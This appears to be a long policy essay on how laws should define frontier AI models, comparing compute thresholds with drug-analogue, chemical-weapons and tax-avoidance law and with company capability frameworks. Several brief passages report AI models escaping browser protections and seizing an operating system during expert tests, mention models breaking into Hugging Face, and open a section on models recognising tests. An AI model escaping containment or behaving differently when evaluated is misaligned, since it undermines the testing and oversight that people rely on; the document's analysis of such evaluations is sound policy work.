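The cheaper option therefore depends on how often the law has to be applied. Suppose a good rule costs $1 million more to write than a standard, and each decision under the standard costs an extra $10,000 in legal advice and argument. The rule is cheaper once there are more than 100 decisions. Speeding is common enough to justify a numerical limit, while a surgeon's negligence in a rare operation probably isn't common enough to justify a detailed rule. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey a law when they can easily find out what it requires.

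Few companies train models near the frontier, and they can afford lawyers, so a case-by-case standard might be tolerable for them. Far more companies fine-tune models or build software around them. Most of these companies need a quick way to learn that the law does not apply to them, which a numerical threshold provides.

The choice between build and effect is separate from the choice between rules and standards, though people often run them together. All four combinations exist:

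| | Settled in advance | Decided case by case |
|---|---|---|
| By build | 10^26 training operations | A chemical structure "substantially similar" to a banned drug's |
| By effect | 300 rounds a minute | An effect on the body "substantially similar" to a banned drug's |

Many complaints about functional definitions are really about the right-hand column. In drug law, American policymakers have tried three of these combinations and considered something close to the fourth.

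### Drugs that resemble banned drugs

The Controlled Substances Act regulates drugs mostly by listing them in "schedules", with the strictest controls on those in Schedule I. A chemist can get around a list by altering a banned molecule slightly. In 1986 Congress responded with the Analogue Act, which treats an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if it resembles a drug in Schedule I or II and the seller intends people to consume it.

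The definition has one clause about chemical structure, one about the drug's effect on the nervous system, and one about the effect the seller claims or intends. Congress did not make clear how the clauses combine. The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2024) describes similar structure and similar effect as alternatives, while GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, describes both as necessary.

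The Supreme Court considered the Act in *McFadden v. United States* (2015), reproduced by FindLaw. Stephen McFadden supplied a video store in Virginia with "bath salts", powders that he compared to cocaine and crystal meth. His labels often borrowed the Act's language, with some reading "not for human consumption" and others listing banned drugs that the product did not contain. A jury convicted him after the judge told it, in effect, that prosecutors only had to prove he knowingly distributed the powders and intended people to take them.

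All nine justices agreed that this was not enough. The government also had to prove that McFadden knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. It could show either that he knew the law controlled the powder, even if he didn't know what the powder was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. Justice Thomas, who later wrote the bump stock ruling, wrote the opinion. McFadden had warned that the Act might be unconstitutionally vague, and Thomas answered that requiring knowledge eases that problem.

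The requirement protects people who could not have known they were breaking the law, but it gives prosecutors more to prove. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) noted that convictions for selling modified drugs could become harder to get. Under subsections that Congress added in 2018 to the section published by govinfo, a disclaimer on a label does not by itself show that the seller didn't intend people to take the drug.

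Prosecutors told GAO that trials under the Act turn into a "battle of the experts", with each side bringing scientists to argue about the molecule and its effects. Researchers can't ethically give an untested drug to people, so there is no definitive test of its effect and the experts have to extrapolate. Three cases about the same substance ended with two findings that it was an analogue and one that it was not. Officials in several offices said they avoid the Act when they can and charge the defendant over some other drug. This is often possible, since at least 143 of 194 fentanyl analogue cases in 2019 also involved another Schedule I drug.

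The experts disagreed about structure as well as effect, so a structural definition does not guarantee certainty if its key words are "substantially similar".

In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) tried a structural rule instead, temporarily banning every unlisted substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of chemical change. Under the order, prosecutors no longer had to prove what a substance does. Congress made the ban permanent with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025). Brisson (2020) also discussed structural class bans as a remedy for the Analogue Act's difficulties.

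DEA credits the class ban with discouraging new variants. It identified 26 new analogues in the 25 months before the order and 12 in the 30 months after it, though China's own class ban in 2019 may also have contributed to the drop. These counts are better evidence than the fall in police laboratories' reported encounters with unlisted fentanyl analogues, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in the next two years. Most of that apparent fall came from reclassification, because DEA had listed 11 analogues by name shortly before the order, which removed them from the count. Those 11 produced another 5,065 reports in 2018 and 2019.

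The class of fentanyl-related substances contains thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) reports criticism that the class may include inactive chemicals and leave out dangerous opioids unrelated to fentanyl. Similar molecules can also have opposite effects. Naloxone, for example, reverses opioid overdoses but is structurally similar to a controlled opioid.

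Congress has considered defining these drugs by effects that a laboratory could check. A 2019 bill would have banned drugs that activate the mu opioid receptor, through which morphine works. An earlier bill, described in the House Judiciary Committee's *Stop the Importation and Trafficking of Synthetic Analogues Act of 2017* (2018), would have let the Attorney General list a drug with a similar structure and an "actual or predicted" effect. The prediction could rest on receptor tests, so officials would not have had to wait for overdoses. Sellers would have had 30 days' notice, but courts could not have reviewed a temporary listing, which could last five years. Neither bill became law. The earlier bill resembles the European Commission's power to designate an AI model below the compute line, because in both cases the duties begin after officials have judged the effect.

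### A weapon defined by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a broader definition than any of these drug laws. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Chlorine is legal for treating drinking water but is a chemical weapon when used in a bomb.

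This definition has worked well for new inventions. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that wasn't on any of the treaty's lists. The treaty already banned it as a weapon, and the member states added such agents to the lists the following year.

But inspectors can't see a purpose, so the treaty relies on lists and quantities for routine checks. A country must declare a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of certain widely used chemicals, including phosgene, and inspectors may visit a site that makes more than 200 tonnes. Chlorine isn't on any of the lists, so inspectors don't routinely track it. They established its use as a weapon in Syria only by investigating after the attacks.

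The definition's breadth caused trouble when the United States copied it into its criminal law. Carol Anne Bond spread irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. Read literally, the definition covered what she did, as three justices pointed out. But the Supreme Court threw out the conviction in *Bond v. United States* (2014), because the majority would not assume that Congress meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons case. A court can narrow an overbroad definition in this way, but Bond had already been sentenced to six years in prison.

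A purpose test would work poorly for most AI models. Their developers intend them for many lawful uses, so nearly every model would pass until somebody misused it. The test would suit specialised add-ons better. If someone trains an adapter only on working software exploits, the training data is evidence of the adapter's purpose, much as an implausibly large quantity of a chemical is evidence of what the chemical is for.

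### Tax schemes that follow the letter of the law

Tax law depends on precise definitions, and well-paid advisers look for ways around them. In the 1920s Evelyn Gregory wanted shares that her company owned, but taking them directly would have been taxed as a dividend. She created a second company, had the first transfer the shares to it, and dissolved it days later, which gave her the shares at a lower tax rate. The steps met the statutory definition of a "reorganization", but in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) the Supreme Court ruled that she owed the dividend tax because the new company had no business purpose.

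Congress wrote a version of this principle into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax saving, and the taxpayer must also have a substantial non-tax purpose for it. The penalty for failing this test is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts. Good faith is no defence.

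Such a test leaves honest taxpayers less certain, and the Internal Revenue Service generally refuses to rule in advance on whether a transaction passes. For about a decade, the agency's examiners needed a senior executive's approval to apply the 2010 provision. Britain's tax authority must also seek an independent panel's opinion before using the country's general anti-abuse rule of 2013, which covers only arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. These safeguards make the power less frightening, but also slower to use and less often used.

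An AI law could adopt the same approach and disregard any step that a company took mainly to stay below a threshold. That could cover a developer that splits one training run between two subsidiaries. It could not cover a developer that falls below the threshold for legitimate business reasons. Anthropic, for example, appears to have trained its models with fewer than 10^26 operations because its methods improved.

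### Can a law ban an outcome?

The same dispute has arisen over proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, the user TsviBT asked whether a fuzzy definition would really matter, given that the legal system uses such definitions all the time.

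In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 LessWrong post, a corporate lawyer objects to how some campaigners define AGI, as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer argues that a ban defined by its final outcome takes effect too late, when nobody is left to enforce it. Society can absorb a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but not a mistake about whether an AI could cause extinction. The lawyer also expects companies to treat fines as a business cost and go as far as the ban allows, as they do with tax law.

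The lawyer instead wanted a ban on specific precursors, such as the ability to replicate without human help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive systematically. Liability would not depend on intent. The proposal followed the example of nuclear arms control, which uses figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium and missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The lawyer warned that if specialists don't define the precursors, politicians will fall back on compute limits and company lawyers will find ways around them.

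Several readers disagreed. One doubted that serious proposals define AGI by outcome, since most they had seen used training compute or chip counts. The lawyer conceded that the claim had been too broad and applied mainly to campaigners. Another reader thought a slogan doesn't need the details of a statute. A third argued for starting with an overly broad ban and narrowing it as knowledge improves, because waiting for the perfect definition uses up time.

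In the most forceful reply, a commenter warned against precise definitions, citing the 1994 assault weapons ban, which defined weapons by largely irrelevant features. The commenter preferred a long list of forbidden activities with a catch-all for any new route to superintelligence, backed by the military power of the United States and China. The lawyer thought a ban written this way would fail because a company's lawyers work from the written text, regardless of how national leaders feel.

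The lawyer is right that a regulator must act before the harm, and a functional definition allows that. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals that *can* kill, and the machine gun law covers weapons *designed* to fire automatically. The lawyer's own precursors are functional too, since replication and deception are things a system does. But nobody can prove in advance that a particular model "could lead to extinction", so that standard is very vague.

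The nuclear comparison is also less simple than the post suggests. International inspectors use the plutonium figure to plan their work, and the missile figures come from an export-control arrangement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, without specifying a quantity. Arms control has therefore combined a broad ban with numbers that inspectors use to decide where to look, much as the chemical treaty does. The commenter's list with a catch-all is closer to that practice than the lawyer acknowledged.

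### Where the gun comparison holds

The comparison between guns and AI is strongest where a law names a fixed mechanism. The bump stock fell outside the legal definition of a machine gun because the trigger still moved once per shot, and agent software falls outside California's SB 53 because it runs a model rather than training it.

It also holds when someone other than the original maker supplies the add-on, as with bump stocks and adapters. A law aimed at the finished combination doesn't apply until the user assembles it, unless the law covers the part itself, as federal law does with Glock switches.

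The other strong parallel concerns agencies that stretch old words to cover new products. Two weeks after the bump stock ruling, the Supreme Court made this harder in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). For forty years, federal courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though they may still give weight to an agency's view, especially one that it adopted early and has held consistently. ATF's view of bump stocks was neither early nor consistent. Still, the new approach would not have changed the result in the bump stock case, because the government had not asked for deference.

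*Loper Bright* leaves Congress free to expressly authorize an agency to define a term or fill in details. A federal AI regulator with express authority to revise a compute threshold would therefore be in a much stronger legal position than one that tried to interpret "training" as including scaffolding. The ruling doesn't bind Europe, or California's courts when they interpret state law. But California's technology department still couldn't broaden a definition itself, because it can only recommend new ones.

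### Where it weakens

Anyone with a rifle, ammunition and a timer can measure its rate of fire. The result varies with the shooter, but the rifle's mechanism sets a ceiling. Nobody knows the ceiling of an AI model, so a low score may mean that the model is weak or only that the tester used a poor harness. A functional definition is therefore harder to write for AI than for guns, and the success of Maryland's law is only modestly encouraging.

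A machine gun's trigger mechanism is also more closely tied to the danger than training compute is. The mechanism is part of what makes the gun fire rapidly, and it works the same way today as in 1934. An inventor has to devise a different mechanism to escape the definition, which happens only occasionally. Training compute is only one of the things that determine a model's ability, so drift steadily weakens a compute threshold even if nobody invents a new accessory. Congress could probably repair the gun law with one amendment on rate of fire, but a compute figure would need regular revision.

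On the other hand, a proxy can be less accurate if it is only used to select cases for closer examination. The machine gun definition has to be right by itself, because someone whose gun meets it has usually committed a crime. Heim and Koessler proposed using a compute threshold to select models for further examination, so a developer whose model is selected by mistake only has to do some extra testing and paperwork. But closer examination can't catch a dangerous model below the threshold, because that model is never selected.

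The last difference is punishment. Judges resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and possessing an illegal machine gun can mean ten years in prison. SB 53 carries only civil penalties, and under its text courts are meant to read it liberally. A judge might therefore accept a looser definition under SB 53 than in a gun case. But even a civil fine requires fair notice of what the law covers, and Europe's fines are large enough for companies to insist on that notice.

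This difference is smaller than it may seem. Thomas thought the words in the bump stock case were clear, so he did not rely on doubt about their meaning, and clear words would bind a court in a civil case too. Strict reading can also spread beyond criminal trials. In *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms Co.* (1992), a manufacturer sued for the return of a $200 tax on a pistol sold with a kit of rifle parts. Nobody faced prison, but the justices who decided the case still gave the company the benefit of the doubt, because the same definition carried criminal penalties elsewhere in the law. If a legislature attaches prison sentences to its definition of a frontier model, courts may read the reporting duties just as narrowly.

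## Can the compute count be repaired?

A legislature that wants to keep training compute as the trigger can change which operations the law counts or raise or lower the threshold. Whether either change is enough depends on the threshold's purpose.

### A filter for choosing which models to test

A month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, Transformer's article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended compute as an initial filter, the role Heim and Koessler gave it. Under this approach, the government would restrict a model only if tests found dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur build a bioweapon.

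The filter exists because testing is expensive. In his veto message, Newsom asked whether the law should ignore compute and look at a system's actual risks. Transformer replied that somebody would then have to run slow, costly tests on every new model, which many start-ups, unlike large companies, could not afford. It thought other filters, such as the number of users or the money spent on a model, tracked ability even less well than compute does. A regulator also can't count users until after release, when it may be too late. Transformer doubted that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about the total.

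The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, took a similar view when it advised Newsom's working group on frontier AI. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. They gave much the same reasons as Heim and Koessler, and added that most companies would know whether they were above the threshold, because training compute totals usually differ by large factors. They recommended capability tests as a complement to compute, because tests are closer to the actual risk, though harder to define and carry out.

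Transformer's defence of a compute threshold depends on dangerous abilities appearing first in the models with the most training compute, because nobody would test the models below the threshold. That was a reasonable assumption in 2024, when GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 had roughly equal abilities and similar compute. Transformer could therefore propose a threshold just above that generation, which the government would raise if the next generation proved harmless.

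It is a worse bet now, because if Anthropic advanced the frontier with models under 10^26 FLOP while some rivals used 10^27, the most capable models are not reliably the ones with the most compute. Transformer also set aside the question of whether the compute threshold should eventually fall as better algorithms give smaller models dangerous abilities, and two years later that question is most of the problem.

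### The efficiency objection

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, published an early critique of compute thresholds in 2024. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises it for policymakers. Doctors can use a threshold for low birth weight because weight has a clear, well-documented relationship with harm. Training compute is less closely related to harm, because cleaner data, tools and new model designs also make models more capable. In one of Cohere's examples, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed BLOOM, with 176 billion.

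Such examples compare parameter counts, and a small model trained on a lot of data can use more compute than its size suggests. BLOOM was also two years older. The comparison is good evidence that methods improve, but weak evidence that compute makes little difference among models of the same year.

In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (Hyperdimensional, also 2024), the AI policy writer Dean Ball built his argument around the point about improving methods. American banking law applies stricter rules to banks above a certain size, but banks generally want to grow, so they tend to move towards the threshold. AI developers, by contrast, would try to use less compute even without a law because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

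Ball thought this left regulators with two bad options. They could keep raising the threshold to keep up with the largest models, but then the law would cover only a few big companies, while smaller companies soon reached the same abilities with less compute. Or they could leave it at 10^26 and, as chips got cheaper, end up supervising much of the industry.

Ball also expected little benefit from regulating the biggest companies, since they already took safety seriously and tested their models. That argument has looked much weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The rest of his case holds up better. The two trends can undermine a compute threshold at the same time, because cheaper computation pushes ordinary models over it while better algorithms let dangerous ones stay under it.

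### Counting later training

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed the most detailed set of repairs. They were writing about President Biden's executive order, which didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted towards 10^26. If C is the original training compute and F is all later fine-tuning, their rule is:

count C + F if F is more than 15% of C; otherwise count only C

The 15% is their estimate of the smallest increase that reliably improves a model in general. They didn't want to count everything, because at the end of 2024 the Hugging Face site listed over a million models, more than 80,000 of them modified versions of Meta's Llama. They put the cost of a 10^26 training run at about $100 million, so adding 15% would cost about $15 million, which few small organisations could pay. The rule applies to the running total, so a developer can't avoid it by fine-tuning in several small steps.

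California has since gone further by counting all later training, so adopting the 15% rule there would weaken the law. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5×10^25 FLOP and adds 10^25 of reinforcement learning. Under California's law, the total is 1.05×10^26, which is over the threshold. Under the 15% rule, the addition is too small to count, so the total stays at 9.5×10^25. The rule would also exclude the kind of reasoning training that transformed DeepSeek's V3 with about 4% more compute.

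The percentage would be more useful for deciding when a second company takes on duties for a model it has modified. Europe sets that threshold at a third of the original training compute. A 15% threshold would catch more of the serious cases and still leave out hobbyists. But companies that modify a model would often not know how much compute was used to train the original, which is also a problem under the European rule.

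### Credit for reuse and expansion

Developers can also save compute by starting from an older model. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the line to match:

adjusted line = ordinary line ÷ saving factor

Their tenfold compute saving for distillation would lower the threshold for a distilled model to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in Europe. For a model enlarged from a smaller one, they suggest a US threshold of 5×10^25, or 2×10^25 to be cautious.

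In the cited experiments, reuse cut the work by a factor of 2 to 50, so a fixed tenfold credit is too harsh on some developers and too generous to others. Measuring the reduction for each model would mean training a second one from scratch for comparison.

It is also unclear what counts as a distilled model. Some developers train almost entirely on a teacher's answers, while others mix a few thousand of them into trillions of ordinary tokens. Web text now includes a good deal of AI writing, so almost every new model has learned something from an older one. If any use of a teacher triggered the lower line, it would apply to nearly every developer.

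Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a simpler rule that would cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. This would stop a company from avoiding coverage by training a large model in private and selling only a smaller copy. They admit that enforcement could get harder as these methods spread. For example, a team of only six built the distilled model Orca. Weil and colleagues would instead divide the duties. One set of paperwork could serve a family of similar models, but rules meant to prevent a particular harm might have to extend to every derivative.

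### Adding running time

Running time is the hardest thing to add, because it isn't a property of the model. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert it into training compute:

adjusted compute = training compute × the training saved by extra running time

In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP counts as 10^26 if the developer raises its usual 10^11 operations per request to 10^15. They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude, but it is four. The 10^26 figure may still be right, because they expect most gains to level off by that point.

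The baseline is a bigger problem. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP at the standard ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has roughly 90 billion parameters, so it uses about 1.8×10^11 operations per token generated. The "normal" request in the example is therefore about one token long. A page of 1,000 tokens would take about 1,000 times the normal compute, so on a literal reading almost any model of that size could cross California's threshold by writing a short essay. A workable rule would need a sensible baseline for each type of task.

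It would also need a separate conversion rate for each one. They estimate that in mathematics and coding, enough extra running time can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 10,000, so a model trained with 10^22 FLOP might count as 10^26. They found hundreds of models above 10^23 FLOP and concede that regulators would struggle to monitor them all. On medical questions, the same extra running time might not improve results at all, as the British tests found.

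Even with the right rates, a developer can't know before release how long its customers will run the model. The law could count only the longest setting the developer offers for sale, which it does know. That would cover reasoning models and the developer's own agents, but it would miss whatever customers build for themselves.

### A lower line for large developers

Lowering the figure avoids all this accounting. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering a developer that meets both of these conditions:

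- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The company had supported California's 10^26 in 2025 but called it a starting point, according to IT之家.

The lower figure leaves some margin for add-ons and better algorithms, though perhaps not for long. Vladimir Nesov guessed that new methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three during 2026. If that happened every year, a tenfold margin would last about two years.

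24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an October post in which David Sacks objected that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Cheaper chips will certainly let many more companies exceed 10^25 FLOP. But under the June framework's financial test, a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget would have no obligations, however much compute it used. Sacks's objection is stronger for successful application companies. One with $600 million in revenue might fine-tune somebody else's open model, and the framework doesn't explain whether that company "develops" a model of more than 10^25 FLOP. SB 53 has the same ambiguity, which would affect more firms if the threshold were lower.

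The financial test also exempts some developers that should worry a regulator. A laboratory with no products and a $900 million research budget would be exempt, although at 2024 prices it could pay for several training runs of 10^26 operations. Weil and colleagues suggest tiered requirements for this sort of problem. For example, a smaller developer might have to report incidents but not pay for the full set of tests.

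Another option is to set a lower compute threshold for one dangerous subject. Biden's order required developers to report models trained on biological sequence data at 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general threshold. This is sensible for specialised models, but someone has to name the subject in advance, and a general model with a biology adapter would still fall under the general threshold.

### Keeping the figure up to date

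Any fixed number will go out of date, which is why Weil and colleagues call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI law. They say legislatures resist it because companies fear sudden changes, legislators fear that an agency will extend the law far beyond its purpose, and the agency may lack the expertise to choose a good number. They propose scheduled reviews, a named agency with its own data and experts, and a clause stating the law's purpose. Such a clause might let the agency add only models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a named risk.

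Anthropic wants an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against giving it too much discretion. SB 1047 would have let a California agency reset the compute figure starting in 2027, whereas SB 53 only allows recommendations to the legislature.

According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 and must follow any federal definition that fits the purposes of California's law. If the legislature passed an ordinary bill during 2027, it would normally take effect in January 2028. On Nesov's figure, a threshold that was right when the department recommended it would be three times too high by then.

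A delegated power is faster only if somebody uses it, and the European Commission has so far left its own line at 10^25.

The Center for Data Innovation objects that two models with identical abilities can face different rules because one took less compute to train. That is true, and no adjustment to a compute threshold will fix it. In August 2026 the group called on Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write a definition based on capabilities instead and revise it as the technology advances. But the federal body would still have to decide which of thousands of new models to test, and training compute would be an obvious first filter.

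### A line that follows the largest models

SB 53 tells the technology department to aim its definition at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". One way to do that automatically would be to cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest:

line = largest known training run ÷ 10

If the largest training run used 10^27 operations, as Sacks's figure suggests, the threshold is 10^26. If somebody then trains a model with 10^28, the threshold rises to 10^27 without a vote. This would keep the number of covered models small, as the Center for Data Innovation and Transformer both want.

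It would be a poor rule for catastrophic risk. A single enormous run could exempt every rival, although their models would be as dangerous as before. A company that matched the largest model's abilities with a twentieth of the compute would also be exempt. Because developers keep their compute totals secret, nobody could be sure where the threshold was.

An early draft of SB 1047 took a cleverer approach, covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations *in 2024*, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Because the date is fixed, a model that used better algorithms to reach that performance with less compute would still be covered, and a bigger model elsewhere wouldn't change the standard. But a developer would have to predict its model's performance and choose benchmarks for the comparison, so the rule would lack the simplicity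 that made compute attractive. Transformer called this approach "a bit of a fudge" but was willing to accept it.

### The four cases under a repaired count

Take a rule that keeps the line at 10^26 and adds up all the training that anyone has done on a model's weights. A company that modifies a model takes on the duties if its own share is more than 15% of the original and the total is over the line. Then add running time, at the slower end of Pistillo and Villalobos's usual rate, where 1,000 times more running time is worth 100 times more training. If the rate applies smoothly, the running time needed to reach the line is:

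multiple of normal running time = (10^26 ÷ training compute)^1.5

For Case D, assume that the rented model took 5×10^25 FLOP to train.

| Case | Cumulative training | Over the line? | Running time that would put it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: developer's own agent | 6×10^25 | No | about 2 times normal |
| B: modified open model | 1.1×10^26 | Yes | none needed |
| C: distilled student | 5×10^24 | No | about 90 times normal |
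| D: customer's team of copies | 5×10^25 | No | about 3 times normal |

Counting cumulative training covers only Case B. In that case, the second company added 37.5%, well over the 15% threshold, so it has the duties and the argument over SB 53's grammar no longer arises.

Adding running time to the count easily catches Case A, and the developer can report the figure because it runs the agent itself. But the count would also catch any other model trained with 6×10^25 FLOP if it reasoned for twice as long as normal. If 1,000 times the normal running time became routine, the effective threshold would be 10^24 FLOP for everyone, and the legislature could have set that threshold directly.

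Most of the repairs don't cover Case C. The tenfold credit for distillation lowers the threshold to 10^25, but the student's compute count is still only half that. The student is also below Anthropic's lower threshold. Counting running time would put it over the threshold only if someone ran it for far longer than normal, or nearly three times as long as normal if the distillation credit also applied. The rule based on the teacher does cover Case C, but it also covers every weak model that learned from the same teacher.

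In Case D, thousands of copies working on one job easily use enough computation to cross the line, but the law fails because the developer didn't run the team and the customer didn't train the model. The developer also can't recognise the team from the amount of computation, since a thousand copies answering a thousand people's emails may use as much as a thousand copies planning one break-in. If the developer is large enough, Anthropic's lower line would at least put duties on it, but those duties would be the same whether or not the customer built the team. A law would have to regulate the use of models to reach the customer, and no way of counting training computation does that.

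## Can capability itself be the legal line?

Lawmakers could stop counting operations and instead regulate any model with a particular dangerous capability, however little computing went into it. The leading AI companies already set such thresholds in their safety policies. These policies are voluntary, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

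### The lines that companies already use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Under the framework, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one.

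Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, sets "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm". In April 2026 Google added a lower tier for significant but not severe risks.

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another covers AI research, and Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if they had probably doubled the pace of AI progress.

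The three companies treat add-ons differently:

| Company | Add-ons in the tests | What leads to a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Best presently-available scaffolds", plus fine-tuning if it will release the weights | A much stronger agent, a significant new feature, or an unexpected jump in an updated or distilled model |
| Google | "Appropriate" scaffolding, running time and other augmentations | A new version whose gains could undermine the earlier case for safety |
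| Anthropic | Left open, because it can't yet specify in detail which tests will decide | A risk report every three to six months, or a significantly more capable model |

Some other developers are less thorough. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that only seven covered elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A law would therefore have to require elicitation explicitly.

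A statute would also need more careful wording than a company policy gets. OpenAI's 2025 definition of Critical hacking ability begins with "a tool-augmented model". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) restates the definition with only "the model", though it explains that the Astra model could do these things "with the right tools and access". That difference is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit when it appears in a company policy. In a statute, a court might have to decide whether the tools count towards what "the model" can do, just as the bump stock case depended on the meaning of a short phrase.

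### The clause that California dropped

California nearly adopted a capability line in 2024. The May draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model expected to perform about as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. Legislators later dropped the performance clause.

The clause would almost certainly have covered the Claude models that Anthropic trained below the compute line in 2026. But when legislators were drafting it, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26, so a company would have had to compare its model with one that might not exist. The clause also measured general performance, so it could have missed a small model that was good at hacking and poor at everything else.

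Governor Newsom raised a similar concern when he vetoed the bill that September. He objected that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models turned out to be just as dangerous. The dropped clause would have partly answered this objection by covering small models with strong general performance, but a specialist model would still have needed a test in its own subject.

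Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that policymakers be able to change a threshold's metric as well as its value. They also noted the lack of a "rigorous science of AI evaluation", which may help explain why the legislature kept using compute for the threshold in SB 53 a few months later.

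The clause's fixed date is still a good idea, and companies use similar baselines. OpenAI compares a model's help with what people could do using 2021 tools, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons suggests a comparison with the best AI models of 2023.

### Why a pass can expire

A capability test measures how well a model does with certain prompts, tools and time limits. The law's real concern is the best result that anyone could get from the model, which may be higher:

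best score with the methods tried ≤ best score with any method

Testers know only the highest level of capability a model has shown so far. A new testing method can raise that level but can't lower it. OpenAI accepts this and treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

Suppose a law covers any model that completes at least half of a set of simulated break-ins. A developer tests its model in March, gets 42%, and releases it with no special duties. In June a stranger publishes agent software that keeps better notes and checks each exploit before moving on. With this software, the model gets 58%. The law now covers the model, even though its weights are the same and the developer has done nothing since March.

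A score above the line is therefore better evidence than a score below it, unless the score is inflated, for instance because the answers were in the model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried about such contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra still did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

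Twenty tasks would be too few for a legal threshold on their own. A model with a 45% chance of solving each task would solve at least half of them in about 41% of runs. A company whose model scored below the line on one run and above it on the next would want to submit the lower score, so the law would have to fix the number of runs and average them. OpenAI also had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and operating system, and Astra broke out of the browser's protections and took full control of the operating system.

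Liu and Han's experiments on harnesses suggest that it would be fairly rare for a model to pass a competent first test in March and fail in June, though a badly connected harness could make the first score much too low. The British security tests found that hacking results keep improving with extra running time.

Good tests are also getting harder to build. In the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. On METR's mostly software-related tasks, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set, and the figure has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

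Timing a task that takes a person 27 hours requires 27 hours of someone's work. A test with 50 such tasks, each tried by three people, would need 4,050 hours of skilled work, or about two years for one full-time employee. At the present pace, the test would be too easy for the best models before that employee finished. On coding and optimisation, the models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested, so it is hard to find better people to compare them with.

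This is a serious problem for a line near the top of the scale, such as Anthropic's threshold for replacing its whole research staff. It doesn't affect a line set well below what the best models can do, because a model that completes every task is clearly over that line.

### Models that recognise a test

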